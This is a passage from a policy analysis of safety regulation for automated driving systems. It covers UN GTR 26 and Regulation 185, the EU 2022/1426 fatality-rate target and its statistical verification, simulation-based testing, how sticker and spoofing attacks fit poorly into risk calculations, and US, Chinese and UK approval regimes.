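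Crashes are too infrequent to give much early warning, so the European Commission has been looking for measures that do. In October 2026 it presented tests of several such measures, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, the American study of everyday driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. The score is the probability that a measure rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, so random guessing would score 0.5.

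These measures work well for ordinary traffic, but an ADS in service would usually have to calculate them from its own sensors. If an attack prevents the car from detecting a van, the car will record a clear road and a comfortable distance. The near miss would not appear in the statistics unless another sensor or a person detected it.

### What the authority checks itself

Much of the authority's job is to examine the manufacturer's work. It audits the safety management system, checks whether the simulator and other test environments are suitable, and assesses the safety case. It may also ask for demonstrations or further tests.

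The authority can then run its own confirmatory tests, on a track or on public roads. Under the January draft of GTR 26, these tests are "at the option of the Contracting Party", and the Alliance complained that the draft doesn't define the scenarios precisely. A confirmatory test checks whether the manufacturer's account of the car is true, unlike the compulsory track tests in Regulation 157.

How well it does that depends on which tests are chosen. Suppose a safety case lists 1,000 scenarios, the car would fail 20 of them, and the authority repeats 30 chosen at random. The authority then has about a 46% chance of finding at least one failure. An experienced tester would do better by picking the scenarios that look hardest, provided the car fails in those. But repeating listed scenarios can't reveal a weakness that none of them covers, such as misreading a stop sign with one particular sticker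 on it.

### Why the drafters moved away from pass marks

Regulation 185 uses a safety case largely because it covers such a wide range of vehicles and places that a set of pass marks would be very long and still incomplete. It includes the pedestrians, cyclists and oncoming traffic that Regulation 157 excluded. Its fifth annex describes how other road users behave, and covers animals in as much detail as pedestrians and cyclists. When the campaign group Sentient Futures proposed in May 2026 that the definition of "other road user" should include animals, some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The experts deferred the proposal to a later meeting, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

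The immature state of the science was another reason not to set pass marks. The Alliance quotes NHTSA's admission, in an earlier rulemaking, that the data, methods and metrics for such standards "do not yet exist". Setting a number too early can do harm, as with the slow-reacting driver in Regulation 157's threshold model. The drafters also had to satisfy countries with opposite systems of enforcement, and a duty to justify safety is easier for all of them to agree to than a detailed test procedure. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) likewise preferred performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones.

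Olleja and colleagues could find the flaw in Regulation 157's threshold model because the regulation includes the model's equations. Under Regulation 185, the corresponding assumptions will be in each manufacturer's safety case. The Alliance wants everyone who reads a safety case to sign a confidentiality agreement, and wants public versions to omit the sensitive parts. If authorities agree, outside researchers may have no way to find similar errors, a drawback that the drafters' supporters seldom mention.

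### "Competent and careful" as a concept

The new rules keep the phrase "competent and careful driver" from Regulation 157 but not the reaction time and braking force that Regulation 157 specified for that driver, so the phrase needs interpreting in practice. The UN working party on automated vehicles (GRVA) has drafted a guidance and interpretation document that covers this and similar points. In May 2026 the UK proposed that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, in a paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026).

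A revision in July went further. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, it treats the competent and careful driver as a "general concept and technology-neutral comparator". Manufacturers may base their comparison on a reference driver, on behaviour or on a combination, and the guidance presumes none of these to be better than the others. They must allow for national differences. If they use data on a population of drivers, they have to select, process and interpret it appropriately. (Olleja's sample of American drivers, for example, was unusually young.)

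The two driver models in Regulation 157 are examples of the reference-driver approach. A behaviour-based approach would check that the ADS does what careful drivers do, such as slowing down where they can't see.

The choice can change whether the same ADS is found at fault. Suppose an ADS passes a row of parked vans at 40 km/h, and a child steps out 15 metres ahead. A reference driver with the reaction time and braking of Regulation 157's threshold model would need more than 20 metres to stop from that speed, so the collision counts as unpreventable and the ADS is excused. Under a behaviour-based rule, the car should have been going slowly enough to stop within the distance it could see to be clear. If it reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², that means no more than about 38 km/h, so the ADS was already at fault before the child appeared. A reference driver would slow early only if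 the manufacturer chose to build that in, as the fuzzy model does for cut-ins.

A manufacturer that can choose its approach may be tempted to pick the one its car passes. The guidance offers some protection because the manufacturer must explain the choice and the authority can reject the explanation. Two authorities might still accept different explanations for similar cars. The guidance is also unfinished. GRVA asked the World Forum to consider it in November 2026, with possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Some countries had wanted it sooner, while others feared that changing the timetable would disrupt their national consultations.

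### The dispute over objective criteria

Consumer Reports accepted the comparison with a human driver as a foundation but called it insufficient "without objective evaluation criteria". It worried more that, under American self-certification, a safety case could become one of many "unreviewed self-attestations", with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its system is safe enough for public roads. It asked for independent assessment by NHTSA or outside experts. It also wanted reports to include the miles driven with the ADS engaged, because a count of crashes means little without them.

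The organisation also cited its own December 2024 poll, in which 59% of American adults strongly supported a "vision test" requiring an automated vehicle to detect and respond to other vehicles, people and objects as well as a human does. Another 20% supported it somewhat. Such a test would set a pass mark for perception, which Regulation 157's driver models do not provide.

The Alliance, which represents the industry, supported the adoption of GTR 26 but agreed with Consumer Reports that the human-driver standard "lacks objective measurement criteria". It also wrote that regulating a manufacturer's processes doesn't in itself set a minimum level of safety. The two organisations disagree about what to do in the meantime. Consumer Reports wants an independent examination of the safety case. The Alliance opposes a compulsory review before deployment, which it considers type approval under another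 name. It argues that no country yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth that the draft calls for, and that third-party reviewers would be no less subjective. For now, it would rely on the absence of unreasonable risk in place of the human-driver standard.

That last proposal doesn't solve the problem, because "unreasonable risk" is no easier to measure than "competent and careful". It also gives an assessor less to go on, since under the "competent and careful" standard they can ask what a careful driver would have done. The point about capacity is stronger, but it also counts against relying on a safety case, which offers little reassurance if no authority can assess it properly.

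Regulators and industry defended the approach more warmly at the vote in June. OICA and CLEPA said that it secured a high level of safety while leaving room for innovation, and several governments welcomed a common framework. In January, however, the Chinese delegate had said that more work was needed and that China's own regulation builds on the draft with "additional and more detailed provisions", as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, called the rules "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework" and declined to treat them as a definitive validation of the technology.

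Consumer Reports' objection applies most strongly to countries that adopt GTR 26 without requiring approval before sale. Under Regulation 185, an authority must grant approval, so the manufacturer's word is never the only one. The quality of the minimum then depends on how many assessors there are, what they know and whether they feel able to refuse, which the text of a regulation can only partly influence.

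### Where deliberate attack fits in

The draft of GTR 26 sets no maximum attack success rate because, as Sidley points out, it has no quantitative performance requirements. Sidley does describe one provision clearly aimed at malicious people, which requires the data recorder to be protected against unauthorised access and manipulation. This would help an investigator after an attack, but it wouldn't prevent one. The Alliance lists ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard, among the standards that overlap with the draft's safety management requirements, so security engineers will probably contribute to the safety case.

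The general duties are broad enough to cover attacks that fool a car's software. If a sticker causes the software to misread a stop sign and the car drives on, the car has failed to respond to a relevant object and has broken a traffic rule. Neither duty, as the commentators quote it, makes an exception for sabotage. However, the Alliance wants the ban on causing collisions softened for the American market, arguing that no system can cope with every obscured sensor or unpredictable road user. A manufacturer could easily make the same argument about a doctored sign.

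Much then depends on whether the attack is "reasonably foreseeable". After the Joint Research Centre's stop-sign experiment, it is hard to call sticker attacks in general unforeseeable, but nobody may know which pattern defeats a particular car until an attacker finds it. The safety case could reasonably cover a class of attacks, such as anything a person could stick on a sign in a minute without tools. But the manufacturer proposes the limits of that class and the authority accepts or rejects them, so two manufacturers could set quite different limits and both obtain approval.

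The method of comparing the car with human drivers also affects whether a vulnerability to attack is detected. A careful driver stops at a stop sign that has a sticker on it, so a comparison with a reference driver would count against a car that failed to stop, if the comparison included that scenario. A comparison of crash rates would not reveal the vulnerability, because an attack that nobody has yet carried out has caused no crashes.

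Obstruction is harder to classify under these duties. If a person stands in front of a driverless taxi and refuses to move, the taxi meets its duty to avoid a collision by staying where it is, but it then blocks the traffic behind it, and the system also has a duty not to disrupt traffic unreasonably. Although the person is arguably causing the disruption, a human driver would probably reverse, find a way round or talk to them. A safety case that properly compared the system with a human driver would have to specify what the taxi does if the person is still there after a minute.

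### Amendments due by January 2029

GRVA agreed in September 2026 on a second phase of work. GlobalAutoRegs reports that at least two rounds of amendments are planned, with intermediate drafts expected by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029. The responsible group is due to hold its first session in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. A separate workshop, which first met in October, lets authorities and manufacturers compare how they apply the rules.

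One of the first tasks is to make the existing text consistent. Sections 6 and 7 of Regulation 185 contain the requirements, and section 8 contains the provisions for assessing them. The UK compared the sections in a paper dated 30 September 2026, three months after the vote. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, it found requirements with no specific assessment provision, assessment provisions with no corresponding requirement, and others that don't match directly. The UK asked whether section 8 should be kept as it is, aligned with the requirements, or removed.

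Some of these gaps may be matters of wording, but a requirement without an assessment provision leaves the authority to devise its own check or accept the manufacturer's claim. Anyone who wants to add a requirement on attack robustness would also have to write the assessment provision, which is the harder part.

The programme also includes remote support. The UK has raised the possibility of requirements for how an ADS should perform when expected remote help doesn't arrive, which could happen because of a gap in mobile coverage or a jammer. Another British paper considers approving an ADS separately from the vehicle, as authorities already do with lamps and tyres. A supplier could then avoid a fresh assessment for every model that uses its system. The paper lists the drawbacks: the requirements are hard to divide, the supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and legal responsibility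 could become unclear.

Japan raised what may become the most difficult item, end-to-end systems, in which one learned model goes from sensor data to driving decisions. In its October 2026 paper it credits them with flexible responses to traffic and with lower costs, because they depend less on detailed maps. Its concerns are that people can see little of how the model reaches a decision, that its behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. Japan proposed to identify the issues first, then discuss them, including whether such systems need requirements of their own, and only afterwards consider amendments. (The Netherlands has suggested regulating AI through a management system of its own.)

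The concerns affect how a manufacturer can argue its safety case. For a system built from separate parts, the manufacturer can claim that the perception software detects pedestrians, that the planning software leaves them enough room, and that the car is therefore safe around them. It can test each claim separately. An end-to-end model may have no separate output showing that it has detected a pedestrian. The manufacturer then can't test detection and planning separately, and the evidence has to come from the behaviour of the whole car.

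Testing for attacks changes in the same way. When perception software is a separate component, a tester can count the pictures of altered stop signs that it misreads. An end-to-end model may never output a label for the sign, so the tester has to count failures to stop, which takes longer but is much closer to what a regulator wants to know. A greater worry is that a failure may not be reproducible. If the car stops at the altered sign nine times and drives through on the tenth, and nobody can make it happen again, the authority can't tell whether the attack worked or the model made an ordinary mistake, and the manufacturer can't show that its next software update fixed the fault.

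## EU Regulation 2022/1426: a fatality-rate target and the problem of rare events

UN Regulation 185 gives no figure for how safe an automated vehicle must be, but an older European rule suggests one. The European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 governs the type approval of fully automated vehicles, which drive without human supervision. A footnote mentions a rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. This rate is very hard to verify. The usual methods depend on knowing how often each danger occurs, so they work poorly for attacks.

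### What the regulation covers

The regulation applies to three uses: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, driving a fixed route between two points ("hub-to-hub"), and automated valet parking, in which the car parks itself. A small-series scheme has limited each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year in the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, in force since 24 March 2026, added an annex of requirements for valet parking so that manufacturers could sell cars with that feature in unlimited numbers. It left the 10⁻⁷ footnote unchanged.

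Annex II of the 2022 regulation sets out what the vehicle must be able to do, and Annex III sets out how an authority checks it. Annex III begins with a minimum set of traffic scenarios, several of which have pass marks. For cut-ins it uses almost the same formula as UN Regulation 157, but allows 0.25 seconds for the brakes to take hold instead of 0.35. At a closing speed of 30 km/h, the vehicle must avoid a collision at any gap above 7.9 metres, compared with 8.7 under the UN rule. A bus with standing passengers can't brake as hard without throwing them over, so the formula assumes it brakes at only 2.4 m/s², and the gap rises to 15.8 metres.

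At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must also avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, or a cyclist at up to 15 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian or cyclist, the regulation allows for some collisions, and the vehicle need only slow down by 20 km/h before impact.

The manufacturer must add its own scenarios to cover "reasonably foreseeable critical situations" in the ODD. The authority chooses the test parameters and must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, because the regulation doesn't allow approval on simulation alone.

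### The legal weight of the 10⁻⁷ figure

Annex II requires the manufacturer to define its own acceptance criteria for residual risk, the risk that remains after the vehicle has met the explicit requirements. The manufacturer must take into account, where available, accident data, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the art. The footnote to "accident data" gives 10⁻⁷ as an "indicative" value that "could be considered" for vehicles entering the market. The manufacturer may use another metric or method if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

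The manufacturer is therefore bound to choose a criterion and justify it, but not to choose this one. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, call the footnote "merely one example". Their document is the Joint Research Centre's guidance for manufacturers and authorities, and is itself voluntary. (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues (2025) followed it with an addendum, also titled *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, on type-approval testing and the ODD.)

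The 2024 guidance gives good reasons not to apply the figure mechanically. It is an average over buses, coaches, lorries and cars across the EU, so it may be far too lenient for a slow shuttle on a hospital site. Data on fatal crashes also over-represent bad driving, which makes the average a weak standard for a system that should match a competent and careful driver. The guidance suggests manufacturers could set a stricter threshold to compensate. But where comparable data don't exist, it lets them rely on expert judgement, so two companies with similar robotaxis could justify quite different targets.

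Besides meeting the overall target, the manufacturer must show that the risk in each safety-relevant scenario is no higher than with a manually driven vehicle. Excellent performance on empty roads therefore can't offset poor performance at pedestrian crossings.

### What proof by driving would take

The most direct way to verify the target is to drive and count deaths. Suppose that deaths occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below $\lambda$, a tester must drive for so long that a fleet with exactly that rate would get through without a death only 5% of the time:

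$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05, \qquad T = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

For a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, this comes to 30 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles running day and night would need nearly three and a half years. If one person died during the test, reaching the same confidence would take about 47 million hours, or nearly five and a half years.

Even a system safer than the target would often fail this test. A fleet twice as safe has a 22% chance of completing 30 million hours without a death, and a fleet ten times as safe has a 74% chance.

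The argument goes back to *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, which expressed it in miles. The report started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that automated cars were no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for a hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock. Measuring the rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it lay below a limit, would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

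Counting less serious events would be quicker. Kalra and Paddock gave a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and at that rate about four million miles without an injury would be enough. But using injuries to estimate deaths assumes that automated cars cause injuries and deaths in the same ratio as human drivers do. A car that rarely has minor collisions but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian when driving fast would seem much safer than it is.

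These calculations also assume that the system doesn't change during the test. Strictly speaking, a manufacturer that changes the driving software every few months would have to start again each time. Waiting for evidence from vehicles in service doesn't help much either. At the small-series limit, 1,500 vehicles would be registered in a year. Running nonstop, they would be involved in about 1.3 deaths a year at the target rate and 2.6 at twice that rate, a difference too small to detect reliably from one year's count.

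### Scenario catalogues and what they cover

Most hours of driving are uneventful, so testers can save time by focusing on situations that matter for safety. Under Annex III, experts can identify these by systematically working out what might go wrong, or engineers can extract them from recorded driving and accidents. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest describing each scenario in layers and then combining the descriptions, so that tests also cover a wet road, a cyclist and low sun together, even though each is fairly harmless alone.

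Five layers with ten possible entries each give 100,000 scenarios, not counting different speeds and distances. The guidance says that nobody is expected to test an infinite number, but it gives no method for deriving a concrete catalogue from the generated scenarios and leaves that choice to the manufacturer.

High coverage means only that the tests include most of what is on the list, and a list of "clean", "dirty" and "partly hidden" signs leaves out altered ones. Testing against a catalogue also doesn't show how often a car will fail on the road. A car that passes 9,990 of 10,000 scenarios might be very safe or very dangerous, depending on how often the other ten occur.

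### Sampling dangerous cases and reweighting the result

To relate test results to a target such as 10⁻⁷, testers weight each scenario by how often it occurs. Importance sampling does this efficiently. As *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains, testers sample from a distribution in which the rare event is deliberately made more common than it really is, then correct for the difference.

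Let $p(x)$ be the probability of scenario $x$ in natural driving and $q(x)$ the probability with which the tester draws it. Let $C(x)$ be 1 if the car crashes in that scenario and 0 if it doesn't. After $n$ simulated trips, the estimated crash rate per trip is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

Suppose a violent cut-in occurs on one trip in 100,000, and the tester makes it occur on half of simulated trips. A crash on such a trip then has a weight of 0.00001 / 0.5, or 0.00002. Out of 2,000 simulated trips, 1,000 contain the cut-in. The car crashes on 30 of these and on none of the others. The estimated crash rate is 30 × 0.00002 / 2,000, or three crashes in ten million trips. With natural sampling, the tester would have needed more than three million trips on average to see a single crash.

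The saving depends on knowing $p(x)$. If the cut-in actually occurs on one trip in 10,000, the true rate is ten times the estimate, and the simulation would not reveal the error.

The example is also weak in a less obvious way, because its low final estimate depends on the assumption that the car almost never crashes when nothing unusual is happening. The tester ran 1,000 ordinary trips without a crash, which by the rule of three shows only that fewer than about three in 1,000 such trips end in one. That limit is 10,000 times higher than the final estimate. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, give a reason to doubt the assumption. They cite a study in which over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes involved no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand.

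Partly for this reason, Liu and colleagues propose that an independent body should run two kinds of test. One resembles a human driving test and checks basic skills, such as following another car and coping with a cut-in, at several levels of difficulty. The other puts the system into simulated traffic modelled on recordings of real drivers. The simulation makes dangerous manoeuvres by other vehicles more frequent and reweights the results to estimate a crash rate. Neither test requires access to the system's internals, so an assessor could use both on an end-to-end system.

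The proposal calls the simulated traffic "adversarial", but the word refers to other drivers' dangerous manoeuvres, such as an aggressive cut-in. The proposal also defines the behaviour it assesses as that of a properly working, error-free system, so a car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit would fall outside that definition.

### Searching for failures automatically

A tester who only wants to find failures doesn't need to know how common they are. A program can run a scenario, measure how close the car came to crashing, alter the scenario, and keep the changes that bring the car closer to a crash. For example, if the car copes when another vehicle cuts in 12 metres ahead, the program can try 10 metres, and then 10 metres with a cyclist alongside.

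Feng and colleagues introduced an influential version of this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Crashes are so rare that a program controlling the surrounding traffic would learn little from most of its attempts, so the method concentrates the learning on the few moments that affect safety. It combines search with sampling so that it can also estimate how often crashes would occur. According to *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026), dense reinforcement learning and related searches showed that learned methods can actively expose failures. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) used dense reinforcement learning to adapt the test environment.

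Newer work often starts from real crashes. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) searches among scenarios taken from crash data. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) also uses real crash data, and notes that a crash usually develops over time rather than as a single isolated event. It lists other current approaches, including models that learn normal traffic patterns and then steer traffic towards danger, and large language models used to work out how a collision could happen.

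Starting from real traffic or real crashes keeps the search from wasting time on unrealistic situations, such as six lorries surrounding the car. This restriction is a drawback when testing for attacks, because an attacker can create a situation that appears in no crash database.

A search can't supply a failure rate by itself. Because the program deliberately looks for crashes, finding 50 is weak evidence of how often the car would crash on the road. If it finds none, the car may be safe or the search may have been poor, so an authority that accepts this result as evidence has to know how thorough the search was.

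### How simplified scenarios can mislead

Simulated scenarios are usually simplified. In Regulation 157's cut-ins, for example, the intruding car holds a constant speed, whereas real drivers speed up, hesitate and brake in stages. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) tested whether leaving out such details changes which systems pass.

The researchers used drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles on German motorways and selected 362 cut-ins, 819 cut-outs and 482 cases in which the car ahead braked fairly hard. None had ended in a crash or near-crash, so they made the cases more dangerous by starting each one at ten following distances, from 2 seconds down to 0.2 seconds. They simulated every case with the recorded movements of the other vehicles and again with several simplified versions. In place of an ADS, they used four driver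 models, including the two from Regulation 157.

A simplified version can go wrong by producing a failure that doesn't occur with the real movements, or by missing one that does. The researchers used the F1 score to measure both kinds of error. Suppose 100 recorded cases end in failure, and the simplified versions reproduce 60 of these but add 20 false alarms. The recall is 60% (60 of 100) and the precision is 75% (60 of 80). The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is 0.67 here and would be 1 for a perfect match.

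For braking by the car ahead, the simplification based on Regulation 157 mostly did poorly because it missed many failures. It replaces the recorded braking with a constant deceleration, which probably hides the hardest braking, since a car that brakes at 2 m/s² for two seconds and then at 8 m/s² for one second averages only 4 m/s². For cut-ins, letting the intruding car accelerate or brake improved the match, while treating the lane change as instantaneous generally worsened it by adding false alarms. No single simplification was best for every scenario, driver model and pass criterion.

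The missed failures are the more serious error for safety, since they could lead an authority to approve a car that crashes in the real version of a scenario it had passed. But adding detail increases the number of parameter combinations and makes the probabilities needed for reweighting harder to estimate. With ten values for each parameter, three parameters give 1,000 combinations and seven give ten million.

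The study tested driver models, not real driving systems, and some of its scores depend on few events. The fuzzy model, for example, crashed only 23 times in the 8,190 simulated cut-outs. The general finding is still convincing because the errors appeared in all three kinds of scenario. De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that Regulation 157 require a justification of the chosen parameters. The EU regulation already requires the manufacturer to provide evidence for the assumptions it uses to turn general scenarios into testable ones, but it doesn't require anyone to compare them with unsimplified recordings.

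### Whether the simulator can be trusted

A small error in the simulator can also distort the estimate. In the reweighting example, the estimate came entirely from 30 simulated crashes. If the simulated tyres grip slightly too well and an accurate simulator would have produced 60 crashes, the real crash rate is twice the estimate.

Part 4 of Annex III therefore requires the manufacturer to justify its simulator in a "simulation handbook". The handbook must state the simulator's purpose, data sources and known limitations. The manufacturer must check the code for errors and find out which inputs affect the results most. It must also compare simulated and real results on measures such as detection rate or time to collision, estimate the remaining uncertainty, and add safety margins where necessary. The authority reviews this documentation and may run its own physical tests.

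The manufacturer sets, and must justify, the level of agreement it considers good enough. The text is also unclear about who judges the competence of the simulation staff. It says that the authority "may not substitute its judgment" on their expertise "with that of the manufacturer". Literally, this forbids the authority from deferring to the manufacturer, but it resembles a common legal phrase that would forbid the authority from overruling the manufacturer.

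Agreement between simulated and real tests under ordinary conditions is weak evidence that a simulator is accurate for attacks on perception. A simulator may reproduce the detection rate for clean stop signs almost exactly but overestimate or underestimate the rate for signs with stickers, because a sticker's effect can depend on the printed colours, the camera's exposure and the angle of view. A tester would have to validate the simulator separately with real altered signs before using it to test thousands of simulated ones.

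False sensor signals are in some ways easier to handle. The regulation defines "sensor stimulation" as feeding artificially generated signals to the component under test. It treats this as an ordinary laboratory technique, but an authority could use much the same equipment to test how a car responds to radar spoofing.

### Why the calculation fails for attacks

The guidance from Ciuffo and colleagues lists three possible causes of residual risk: failures of hardware and electronics, weaknesses in how the system perceives or behaves, and security attacks. Its quantitative methods cover only the second. For attacks, it says there is little experience in the EU of evaluating the risk for an ADS and refers the reader to UN Regulation 155.

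An engineer could try to include attacks anyway by treating an altered sign as one more scenario in the reweighting formula. Suppose one in 100 encounters with such a sign leads to a death. If a car encounters one every billion hours, the attack adds 10⁻¹¹ deaths per hour, which is negligible. If somebody publishes the design and people copy it, a car might encounter one every 10,000 hours. The attack would then add 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour, ten times the whole indicative target, even though the car and its software have not changed.

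Unlike the frequency of snow, the frequency of an attack depends partly on how well the attack works. It may also depend on the approval process, because people can use published test results to choose which designs to try. More driving data won't determine $p(x)$, because attackers can change their behaviour after the data are collected.

A regulator could prescribe a frequency for every manufacturer to use, such as one altered sign every 100,000 hours. This would make the results comparable, and rules already contain assumptions of this kind. Regulation 157, for example, requires an ALKS to assume that there is a fast car behind it that it cannot see. But the resulting death rate would largely reflect the regulator's assumption, so it would no longer be a measurement that anyone could compare with accident data.

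Limiting the scenario catalogue to what is foreseeable creates a similar problem. Ciuffo and colleagues describe a sudden cut-in combined with full braking on a clear, fast road as extremely unlikely. It is for ordinary drivers, but not for someone staging a crash for the insurance money. The EU rule on braking by the car ahead, like the one in Regulation 157, also makes an exception after a cut-in.

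The regulation's provisions on hostile acts focus on the vehicle. The manufacturer's hazard analysis must cover "intentional tampering of the ADS", while the analysis under Regulation 155 covers cybersecurity threats. Putting a sticker on a road sign is tampering with the road, not with the ADS. After approval, the manufacturer must notify the authorities of serious collisions without delay, but it reports cybersecurity events and tampering only once a year unless they also fall into a more urgent category. A new attack could spread widely before the annual report.

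Some of the methods still work without $p(x)$. In the earlier example, the car crashed in 30 of 1,000 violent cut-ins, and that proportion is valid however rare such cut-ins are. In the same way, a tester can measure how often a car fails under a defined attack, with far less testing than the 30 million hours of driving. Automated search doesn't need natural frequencies either, as long as the program is allowed to try things that ordinary traffic would never produce.

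Such results could also be used under the regulation's scenario-specific criterion, which compares the ADS with a manually driven vehicle in each safety-relevant scenario. If an authority accepted "a stop sign with a sticker on it" as one of these scenarios, the manufacturer would have to show, however rare such signs are, that the car was no more dangerous there than a human driver, who would normally stop.

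The 2026 rules for valet parking contain a test that comes close to this, because it lets the tester choose objects that the car is likely to miss. The tester places objects in the car's path that are difficult for its particular sensors to detect, such as those with a very uniform surface, weak contrast with the background or unusual reflectivity. Nobody has to show how often drivers meet such objects in car parks. The test applies only to parking at up to 30 km/h, and the European Commission wrote it to check the limitations of sensors, without mentioning deliberate deception.

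## National rules in the United States, China and the United Kingdom

The United States, China and the UK all voted for GTR 26 in June 2026, but they have very different systems for deciding whether a driverless car can be used. In the United States, the manufacturer makes most of that decision. In China, a ministry decides, partly on the results of tests by outside laboratories. In the UK, a government minister will decide, using principles that go before Parliament for approval.

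| | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides before deployment | The manufacturer, unless the car needs a federal exemption or a state permit | The industry ministry | The Secretary of State for Transport |
| Level of driving required | No federal level yet | At least that of a qualified and attentive driver | Equal to careful and competent drivers (draft) |
| Tests named | None for the ADS | Track, road and simulation tests under national standards | None fixed |
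| Rules on attack | No federal rule specific to the ADS | A separate mandatory cybersecurity standard | Left to separate cybersecurity rules, still in preparation |

### Who decides before deployment

US federal standards set minimum performance requirements for the vehicle and leave its design to the manufacturer. NHTSA acknowledges that it wrote them assuming a human driver. They cover equipment such as brakes and wipers, but not how well the vehicle is driven. A manufacturer can therefore add an automated driving system (ADS) to a car that keeps its steering wheel and pedals, certify that the car meets the standards, and sell it without prior federal approval of the system's driving performance.

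A car without manual controls usually fails to meet some standard written for a driver, such as the one that requires a display of the selected gear, so the manufacturer needs an exemption to sell it. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes how the agency now handles applications for these exemptions. The agency can grant an exemption on any of four grounds, including that the vehicle's overall safety is at least equal to that of vehicles that meet every standard. Under an approach announced in June 2025, the exemption comes with an "operational authorization", which sets terms for how the vehicles may run. NHTSA can revise these terms quickly, for example to let a slow local shuttle cover a larger area as its software improves. On 31 July 2026 the agency opened a 30-day comment period on its guidance for applicants.

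NHTSA thus has the most control before deployment over cars without a steering wheel, although the steering wheel has little to do with how well the software drives. It may lose some of this control. NHTSA (2026) lists three principles of the federal framework for automated vehicles announced in April 2025: the safety of current operations, the removal of unnecessary regulatory barriers, and commercial deployment. Under the second principle, the agency has proposed dropping the gear-display, defrosting and wiper requirements for automated vehicles without manual controls. As such changes take effect, fewer vehicles will need an exemption, and NHTSA will have fewer opportunities to impose conditions.

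States can still impose their own rules. Since 2018 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has issued separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. The state's Public Utilities Commission licenses companies that carry paying passengers. The DMV can withdraw permission quickly. In October 2023 it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, three weeks after a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path.

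In China, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) decides which vehicle models may enter the market. Automated vehicles have so far entered through a pilot scheme that MIIT runs with the ministries for police, housing and transport. MIIT's 2023 guide to the scheme, *智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点实施指南（试行）*, confines the vehicles to designated areas of the cities where they operate and requires each manufacturer to have full-time teams for functional safety, cybersecurity and software updates. China has since conditionally approved two Level 3 models, according to Cheng (2026), in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*.

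The authorities issued those rules as standard GB 44721-2026 on 30 July 2026, and they take effect on 1 July 2027. They apply to passenger and goods vehicles at Levels 3 and 4 but not to automated parking, for which MIIT is consulting on a separate standard. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) explains that a plain "GB" standard is mandatory, so nobody may make, import or sell a product that fails it, while "GB/T" marks a recommended standard. The compiler of this English guide used language models and checked the list with experts in China.

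The UK will make two decisions about each vehicle. The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains that type approval covers the technical standards, including UN Regulation 185 once it is in force. The Secretary of State for Transport then decides whether to authorise the vehicle under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. To pass the Act's "self-driving test", a vehicle must have a feature designed to let it travel autonomously and be able to do so "safely and legally". The Act also provides for licensed operators, who are responsible for journeys with no responsible person in the vehicle.

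Most of this system is not yet in operation. Business Car reports that the government aims to have the regulations in place from the second half of 2027. Until then, companies can run trials and, under a separate scheme, apply for permits to carry passengers. In *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, the transport minister, Lightwood (2026), promised in April 2026 that the safety of these services would be independently assessed. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses criteria for consenting to such services, including road danger, congestion, accessibility and how the cars interact with emergency services.

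### The safety-case bill in Congress

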